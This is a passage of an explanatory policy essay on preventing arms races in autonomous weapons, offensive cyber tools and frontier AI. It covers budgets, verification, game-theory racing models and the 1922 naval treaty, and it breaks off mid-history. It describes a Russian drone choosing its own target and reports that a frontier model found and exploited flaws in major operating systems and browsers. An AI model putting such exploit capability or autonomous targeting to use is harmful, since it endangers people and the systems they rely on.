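# Allied Coordination to Prevent an Arms Race in Autonomous Weapons, Offensive Cyber Tools and Frontier AI

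## What counts as an arms race here, and what could allies do about it?

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military capability largely in response to one another. Britain and Germany ran one in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran one in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Officials and journalists now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence, usually referring to weapons that choose their own targets, software for breaking into other countries' computers, and the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States and its allies compete with China and Russia in all three. Allied governments could act together to try to prevent such a race, or to slow one that has already begun. It would be hard to do this without becoming weaker than a rival that does not hold back.

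### When a build-up becomes a race

Most replacement of old military equipment is ordinary modernisation. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, distinguishes this from an arms race using criteria the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Two or more states must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. They must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Under these criteria, normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. A state that buys new technology with a particular rival in mind is still modernising if its spending grows at the normal rate.

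By that standard, Scharre saw no AI arms race in 2021. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7% of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1% and described an "adoption competition", a contest over whose armed forces can put the technology to use.

In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027, an increase of 42% (Edwards, 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*). More than $74 billion of it was for drones and defences against drones, triple the 2026 level. The request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that had received $225.9 million the year before. But that jump overstates the real growth, because the new figure gathers all unmanned programmes under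 one heading for the first time, including training and maintenance, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*). The $54 billion was also only a request. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

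Wallace's test also requires a second country and a reaction between the two. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* shows some sign of reaction, since it justifies the committee's spending by the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). It puts the resulting defence budget at 3.22% of national output, well below the Cold War average. The case for calling the competition in drones and autonomy an arms race looks much stronger than it did in 2021. The case is weaker for AI as a whole, partly because so much of the money is private and has nothing to do with weapons.

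Some analysts would drop the phrase "arms race" altogether. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that "AI is not an arm" and that talk of a race is usually political rhetoric, whether the speaker wants more spending or more caution. Such rhetoric is common. Quaranto, for example, cites a strategy that Hegseth announced in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Jacobsen and Liebetrau, however, think rhetoric is only part of the explanation. They trace the competition to a belief in technological superiority that has dominated US military thinking since the 1970s, and they point to a narrower race between offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which AI is speeding up.

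Commercial competition is different from an arms race, at least at first. In the summer of 2026, Chinese companies released five strong AI models in eight weeks. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, completed a complex test task for $0.03, compared with $3.15 for the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers*. This price war starts to resemble a military build-up when governments treat the companies as national champions. Asked about safety controls on American models, President Trump said he did not want to restrict them so much that "we come in second to China".

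### Three technologies

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. Its operators had programmed it to go to the station, but its onboard computer picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, once it was close, as Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers suspected that the drones used in this and similar attacks had no pilots because they had no antennas. With earlier drones, a person chose the target and AI steered only the final stretch, or "last mile".

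McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls even the Zaporizhzhia drone only partly autonomous, because people had chosen the general area. McAuliffe's clearer example is the V2U, another Russian drone, which has been in use since early 2025 and can select and attack targets after launch. Drones with any AI guidance still seem to be a small percentage of the millions the two sides have used.

Offensive cyber tools are the software, knowledge of flaws and infrastructure that an attacker uses to break into, spy on or disrupt someone else's computer systems. Most large programs contain flaws, and a program that takes advantage of one is called an exploit. In early 2026 researchers obtained an exploit, written by an AI model, for FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. It gave a person with no account on the machine full control of it.

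That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an example of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening to find a way into a system and had a working exploit by morning. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

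Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also make the model better at repairing flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, though they are less sure about the next few years. A civilian company can now produce a serious cyber capability as a by-product, which is awkward for governments because a limit on military programmes alone would not cover it.

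The link from frontier AI to autonomous weapons is looser. The Zaporizhzhia drone carried a commercial minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, and its software, which recognised a few kinds of object, did not need a frontier model. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expect the link to strengthen. They predict that advanced AI will help armed forces design weapons, plan operations and coordinate drone swarms, and they think it could cut the time needed to convert civilian drones to military use from months to hours.

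The three also differ in ways that affect what states can agree about them.

| | Autonomous weapons | Offensive cyber tools | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The drone, but not the software that picks the target | Very little before an attack | Commercial products and data centres, but not unreleased models or secret uses |
| Cost | A few hundred dollars for the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone | Under $20,000 for a thousand AI searches for flaws in one operating system | Very high to train, often cents or a few dollars per task to use |
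| Ease of copying | Easy for the software; airframes need factories | Very easy, until the owner of the target repairs the flaw | Easy if the developer publishes the model; otherwise rivals can only imitate its answers |
| Who builds them | Arms makers and armed forces, often with commercial parts | Intelligence agencies, armed forces, criminals and, increasingly, AI models | A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese |

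At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and most are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Estimates of the gap vary with the date and the test. In May, US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November, the gap may have widened again to as much as nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

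### Arms control, norms and verification

Arms control means agreed limits among states, including enemies, on having, building, testing or using weapons. These can include numerical limits set by treaty. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may or may not be written into law. It may begin as a statement by one government that others come to accept. Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement.

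Verification is the hardest part of arms control for AI. Vaynman and Volpe compare it with nuclear energy. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces, because the technology is kept in separate buildings and has few other uses. To find out what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how an army uses it. Few states would show a rival all that. In Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian uses look alike and the inspection needed to tell them apart would expose too much.

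Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in his response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts. It is hard to tell military AI software from civilian software, and a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. The Zaporizhzhia case fits quite well, since investigators confirmed what the drone was by examining wreckage.

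None of these writers concludes that agreement is hopeless. Kahl suggests starting with measures that need little inspection, such as advance notice of exercises with drone swarms. Vaynman and Volpe would have states deliberately make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by requiring separate hardware or a hidden digital mark. As a precedent, they point to long-range missiles and space rockets, which looked much the same in the early 1960s. The two became easy to tell apart after the superpowers put their missiles in hardened underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground, though they did so for reasons unrelated to arms control.

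### The states and their groupings

Allies can coordinate through several bodies with overlapping membership. NATO is the mutual-defence alliance of 32 North American and European countries. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it matters most for cyber operations. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Some important partners belong to none of the three, including South Korea, which makes many of the world's memory chips.

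China and Russia belong to none of these groups, so agreement within them is easier but binds fewer of the states that matter. China, Russia and the United States are all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

China and Russia pose different problems. China has companies close to the frontier of AI that want very large numbers of advanced chips. Russia has no comparable developers, but it has years of experience with drones in combat and can manage with cheap parts. McAuliffe notes that Russia turned to Iran for attack drones before it could mass-produce its own.

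### Four courses open to allies

Allies can agree not to build or use certain weapons, or to slow frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up, which is known as pacing. They can do this without rivals' permission, but the more capability they give up, the more their restraint depends on what rivals do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, as Qian recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

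Allies can try to persuade others through norms. In 2023 the US State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) urged Washington to work with its closest allies to turn an American statement into a shared one. The Netherlands took a similar route that year with a global commission on military AI, GC REAIM, which produced *Responsible by Design* (2025). Such norms are quick to write and need no inspectors, but a government that ignores them has little to fear beyond criticism.

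Denial means keeping key inputs from rivals, mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or technology to foreign buyers. It works better on some inputs than on others. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has delayed model releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips. But the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia product that the company does not sell in Russia but that is easy to buy from resellers. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cited the case as a sign of how hard it is to keep technology from adversaries. A few hundred such modules are much easier to smuggle than the contents of a data centre.

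Finally, allies can negotiate with rivals as a bloc. A common position makes it harder for Beijing or Moscow to play one ally off against another, and a bloc has more to offer than any member alone. Negotiating as a bloc is slower, though, because the members must first agree among themselves.

Denial can make negotiation harder, because a government that is trying to hold back another country's technology will struggle to convince that country that it means no harm. Karl Mueller, whose chapter in Kreps and colleagues is about preventing attacks on AI projects, makes the general point that foreign audiences believe actions over words, and that racing hard to win can make reassurance more difficult. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but also strengthen it. Export controls can also help negotiation, because a government can offer to lift them as part of a deal, and a rival that feels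 no pressure may see no reason to talk.

Denial is also hard to reconcile with restraint. On a recent visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue for tighter export controls so that the United States could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough.

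## Why would states race if all of them would be safer holding back?

The size of the lead a government needs depends on what it expects its rivals to do and how badly it would suffer if it guessed wrong. Two states can both prefer that neither arms and still end up arming against each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two standard explanations for this, which call for different remedies.

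### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or to arm. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state's best outcome is to arm while the other holds back. Its second best is for both to hold back, its third is for both to arm, and its worst is to hold back while the other arms. The table scores these outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

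| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A scores 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both arm and score 2 each, when both could have scored 3 by holding back. A promise would not help, because each would still gain by breaking it. Enforcement would help if inspectors could catch cheating and other states could impose a penalty worth 2 points. Arming while the other side held back would then score 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for holding back, so neither side would gain by cheating.

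The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but any of them can run off after a rabbit and spoil the hunt for the rest. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to disarmament (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*).

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
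| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now both states like mutual restraint best, and once they have it neither gains by arming. But if A expects B to arm, A should arm too, so assurance that the other side will hold back matters more than enforcement. If the scores measure how much A values each outcome, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If holding back alone would be a disaster, scored at −5 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 87.5% sure. So a government can want restraint, trust its rival a fair amount and still arm. Jervis makes the same point about the hunters, where a man who will starve if he misses one meal goes after the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his friends.

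Arming is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma that states face only once. If they face it repeatedly, with no known end, a state that cheats today can lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow, which makes the problem more like a stag hunt. Competition in drones or cyber tools repeats in this way, but competition in frontier AI might not if rivals could never catch up with the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system.

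This is one reason the prisoner's dilemma appeals to people who want their own country to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the dilemma as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that could match people at most mental tasks). The paper rejects that case, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, brings less benefit than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race.

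### The security dilemma

States often frighten one another by arming, a problem Rousseau's hunters do not face when they hunt. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Even a state that trusts its rival's current leaders has to worry about their successors, whom nobody can bind.

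Jervis argued that how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether forces meant for attack look different from those meant for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Most dangerous: arms races are likely, and a crisis gives each side a reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find policies that suit them all |
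| They look different | Peaceful states can arm without threatening others, but aggression may pay; purchases of offensive weapons give warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

When defence has the advantage, a state might offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with 50 cents of defences. Each response is then smaller than the move that provoked it, and the build-up levels off. If the defender needs two dollars instead, each response is larger and the build-up continues. When offensive and defensive forces also look alike, a peaceful state buys the same weapons as an aggressor, so a worried neighbour can't judge either state's intentions from its purchases.

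A mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can be as dangerous as weapons that give them one. European leaders in 1914 thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defender so heavily that, in Jervis's judgement, Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood their technology.

Technology can also separate attack from defence. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, so each side watches the other's numbers. Missiles on submarines, however, are poor weapons against other submarines. If both sides rely on them and want only to be able to retaliate, each can decide how many it needs without counting the other's.

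Autonomous weapons and cyber tools mostly belong in the upper row of the table. A drone can defend a trench or attack one, and an AI model that finds software flaws so they can be fixed can also find them for attackers to exploit. It is less clear whether attack or defence will have the advantage.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

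This gives some support to people who want the United States to get further ahead before it slows down, since a country with a long lead risks less by pausing. But a state that is safe because it is much stronger than its rivals can also exploit them, which gives them more reason to arm. Jervis thought the best position was one in which a rival's cheating would do a state little harm at first, but a breakdown of cooperation would harm it greatly in the long run.

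### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes how economists and political scientists have used them since. For two similar states, the equation for each is:

change in own arms = k × rival's arms − a × own arms + g

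Here k measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival. The term a stands for fatigue, or how much existing arms hold back further spending, and g stands for grievance, the hostility that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival. Setting the change to zero shows that the build-up stops when each side's arms equal g ÷ (a − k).

Let fatigue a = 1 and grievance g = 10. If each side's reaction to the other's arms is k = 0.8, arms settle at 50 on each side. With k = 0.5 they settle at 20, and with k = 0.9 at 100. Once k exceeds 1, each side's reaction outweighs its fatigue and arms grow without limit. Small changes in how nervously states react can therefore change arms levels a lot when k is close to 1. Halving g also helps, lowering arms from 50 to 25 at k = 0.8.

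Adding a third state can make a stable rivalry unstable. With k = 0.6, two rivals settle at 25 each. If three mutually hostile states each react to both others, the combined reaction is 1.2, and all three arm without limit. That is a little worrying for the United States, China and Russia, although China and Russia do not arm against each other as the example assumes.

The statistical evidence for Richardson's equations is weak. Richardson fitted them to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially as the model predicts. But spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are reacting to a third party. Smith concludes that researchers have found limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the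 time both became nuclear powers.

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), the political scientist James Fearon similarly objects that states in Richardson's model make no choices, and that states in the prisoner's dilemma cannot use the weapons they build. In Fearon's own model, two equal states may stop arming once a sudden breakout would no longer bring enough of an advantage.

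### Pressures at home

Some scholars doubt that rivals' actions explain much about why states arm. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, considered the action-reaction account "highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that states arm mainly to satisfy their own military institutions. Others point to authoritarian rule, the demands of leading an alliance, interest groups such as manufacturers with weapons to sell, or new technology that an army may want simply because it exists.

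Jervis connects these pressures to the security dilemma. When a military-industrial complex gives a government reasons besides security to value arms, even states with no wish to expand find it especially hard to cooperate. Urgent domestic needs make cooperation easier and can slow a race, because buying weapons then means giving up more urgently needed schools or hospitals.

Elections can also discourage restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a pause that benefits a country over 20 years may look unattractive to a party that has to win a presidential election within four. They describe this as games inside the game between nations, but leave it out of their model.

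Companies also have a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on a foreign rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI systems are becoming cheap to run faster than people are becoming able to check their work. A company that deploys an unchecked system keeps the profit, while much of the risk falls on others. The paper recommends liability rules that would make companies pay for the risks they create. A government can introduce such rules without China's agreement.

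Which explanation is right matters for allied policy. Reassurance from Beijing should reduce American spending on drones if that spending is mostly a response to China's, but will do much less if it is mostly driven by the interests of the armed forces and their suppliers. The two explanations are hard to separate, partly because officials who want money for domestic reasons can always cite a rival as justification.

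### Cutting corners to finish first

In a race to build a new technology, unlike a race to pile up existing weapons, competitors can endanger everyone by being careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

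Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, provided it is safe. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
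| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety is worth the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are also weak. When every team's capability is known to all, a strong team with a close rival also takes risks, because a small reduction in safety could decide who wins.

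Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, which reduces the number of teams, and building trust and sharing technology, which reduce enmity. These remedies would suit allies well, who can merge their projects with each other more easily than with China's. But most of the enmity is between the blocs, and a merger within one bloc would not reduce it.

The finding about information depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and more than 99% when it is 50.

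When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart in capability have little reason to take risks. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead is very likely to decide the outcome, which in one example means a decisiveness above about 6. In the model, a race is also more dangerous when the eventual loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, as it could if both sides test their systems along the way.

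The main historical case is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans could not check his claim, their air force believed it was far behind, and the country hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

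In the satellite race, by contrast, knowledge of a rival's progress sped up the competition. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, had a satellite in orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, but they do show why a general rule in favour of openness or secrecy would be unwise. Publishing exact figures for the gap between American and Chinese AI models would calm the competition if a lead of a few months hardly matters, and could make it worse if such a lead is decisive.

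### When slowing down pays

In the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety once. But AI companies can watch each other and change course, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety work advances at a steady pace regardless of their choices. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety work, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time.

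A behaviour is stable if neither firm would gain by changing course alone, and the level of hazard determines which behaviours are stable. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, both racing and pacing are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the hazard is high.

A numerical example helps. Let the firms discount future profits at r = 0.15 a year, and let safety work advance at half of full speed (g = 0.5). A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Let α − β = 0.1, so that when both race, both firms' profits grow by 10% a year. In the simplest version, with the same hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety work, the values for two firms that start level with safety work and with each other are:

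pacing together = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 10

racing together = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard)

These are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit. The last column of the table also assumes that α = 0.2.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

Each firm controls only its own speed, so comparing the joint payoffs is not enough to predict what the firms will do. At a hazard of 0.08, both would be better off if both paced. But a firm that is sure its rival will race does better to race too, because by slowing down alone it would gain a short period of safety and lose ground. Pacing becomes possible at a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here, and racing remains stable up to (1 − g)α, which is 0.10. Between these two values, the firms are in effect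 playing a stag hunt, and each needs assurance that the other will pace.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier. If it advanced at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, racing would stop being stable at a hazard of 0.04, and pacing would be the only stable outcome at 0.08. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with the gap between capability and safety. But pacing has to start early enough. At a hazard of 0.08, two evenly matched firms would pause to let safety work catch up if that took less than about 2.3 years. If it took longer, they would keep racing, because they would lose growth during the pause and still face danger from the systems they had already built.

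Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and a firm could speed up in secret during that time. If safety work slows development to half of full speed, a firm that cheats for a year before anyone notices gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed development, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races. At intermediate hazards, pacing therefore survives only if cheating is detected soon enough. In the example, the longest tolerable delay in detection is about two years at a hazard of 0.06 and about eight at 0.08. At low hazards pacing fails even with the shortest delay, and at high hazards it survives any delay.

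This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals was dangerous. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. A firm has less reason to cheat if it knows its rival will notice and race in return. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, track companies' internal progress. They study whether pacing can be stable at all, while a separate model by Gan covers how long an agreement would last.

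Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model it. Some differences between states and firms would favour restraint. A government that cares about its citizens loses far more in a disaster than a company loses in profits. And when two armed forces advance together, the gains may largely cancel out, leaving α − β close to zero. The hazard needed for pacing would then also be close to zero, while the point at which racing stops being stable would not change. At nearly every hazard level below that point, the outcome would depend on trust. Other differences could work against restraint. States can go to war or sabotage each other, and a fall in profits does not capture what a government fears from a hostile power with better AI.

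### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states, and argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and if a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the states are equal and the winner takes all, which choices are stable depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If it is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, only racing is stable. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, and above 8.9 only a mutual pause is stable. If the loser kept 30% of the benefits, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, which supports promising to share the gains.

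Under their formulas, however, a long lead can make the leader willing to pause but not its rival. Suppose the catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. Two equal states could then sustain a mutual pause. If one were far enough ahead to win 88% of the time at equal effort, it would pause, but the state behind would race, since cutting corners would be its only real chance of winning.

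Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion about catastrophe. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that a rival will deploy its system if the other side waits. In simplified form, let q be the chance of a catastrophe costing D, V the value of winning and S the value of coming second. Then:

deploying first = (1 − q)V − qD

waiting = (1 − q)S − qD

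The catastrophe, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better as long as V exceeds S, however large D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Smaller disasters would not serve as a warning either, because the winner would still get the prize.

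Who is right depends on whether a state can lower the danger by waiting. If its rival will take the same risk regardless, Tan is right that the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant. If waiting might lead the rival to wait as well, or give a more careful state a chance of winning, then q is smaller in the second line and D matters again. Tan's assumption fits a contest in its final weeks better than one in which governments still have years to talk. Tan also proposes having the winner share the prize, or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage.

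Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. It shows growing concern but does not show that any government would give up a possible lead. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

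The argument from shared catastrophe is much weaker for autonomous weapons and offensive cyber tools. Tan suggests that it may extend to autonomous weapons, but a malfunctioning drone mostly harms people nearby, and a stolen cyber tool usually harms someone other than the state it was stolen from. Fear of destroying themselves along with their rival is unlikely to be states' main reason for limiting these weapons. They have other reasons, including the risk of accidents and escalation.

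### Does calling it a race help to cause one?

Unlike sporting races, arms races have no start or finish, as the historian Joseph Maiolo points out in a passage that Smith cites. Nobody can win the competition in drones once and for all, for example. Several of the AI models above do assume a finish, because the prize goes to whoever builds the decisive system first, and this gives each side a reason to hurry. If AI instead brings many small advantages that rivals soon copy, the models overstate the reward for hurrying.

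How people describe the situation can also change what they do. In a stag hunt, a government convinced that its rival is racing will race too, which confirms the rival's own suspicions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that opponents of AI regulation cite the danger of falling behind competitors.

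Jervis found an older example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, the memorandum said, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

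However, dropping the word would not make a real rival disappear. Between the world wars, Britain and France knew that overreacting to German rearmament could provoke Germany, and they believed that defence would keep its advantage. Their approach would have worked well if Germany had been satisfied with its borders, but Germany put its money and effort into finding ways to break through their defences.

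## When have rivals and allies agreed to limit weapons before?

Britain and France failed to contain Germany between the world wars, but Britain did help to stop an arms race in battleships by agreement. The other main competitors were the United States and Japan, which was then Britain's ally.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War the United States and Japan continued large naval building programmes, and Britain struggled to keep up. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building capital ships (the largest warships, mainly battleships) for ten years, scrap those under construction and fix their fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6, with Japan at 6. Tadashi Nakatani, writing in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how this proposal became the starting point for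 the rest of the talks.

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also promised not to transfer their warships to other navies or build oversized ones for them, which closed an obvious loophole.

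Britain gave up a naval lead under the treaty. Its fleet was almost 50 percent larger than America's by the Japanese delegation's count, but many of its ships were becoming obsolete, and it could expect to fall to third place in an unrestricted arms race. The treaty also didn't limit the number of cruisers, which Britain needed to protect its sea routes.

Japan found the terms hardest to accept. Its navy calculated that it needed 70% of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy had reached much the same figure, so the United States insisted on 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Kato Tomosaburo, the admiral who led the Japanese delegation, overruled his officers and accepted 60% for the sake of Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. In return, the three main powers agreed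 not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan.

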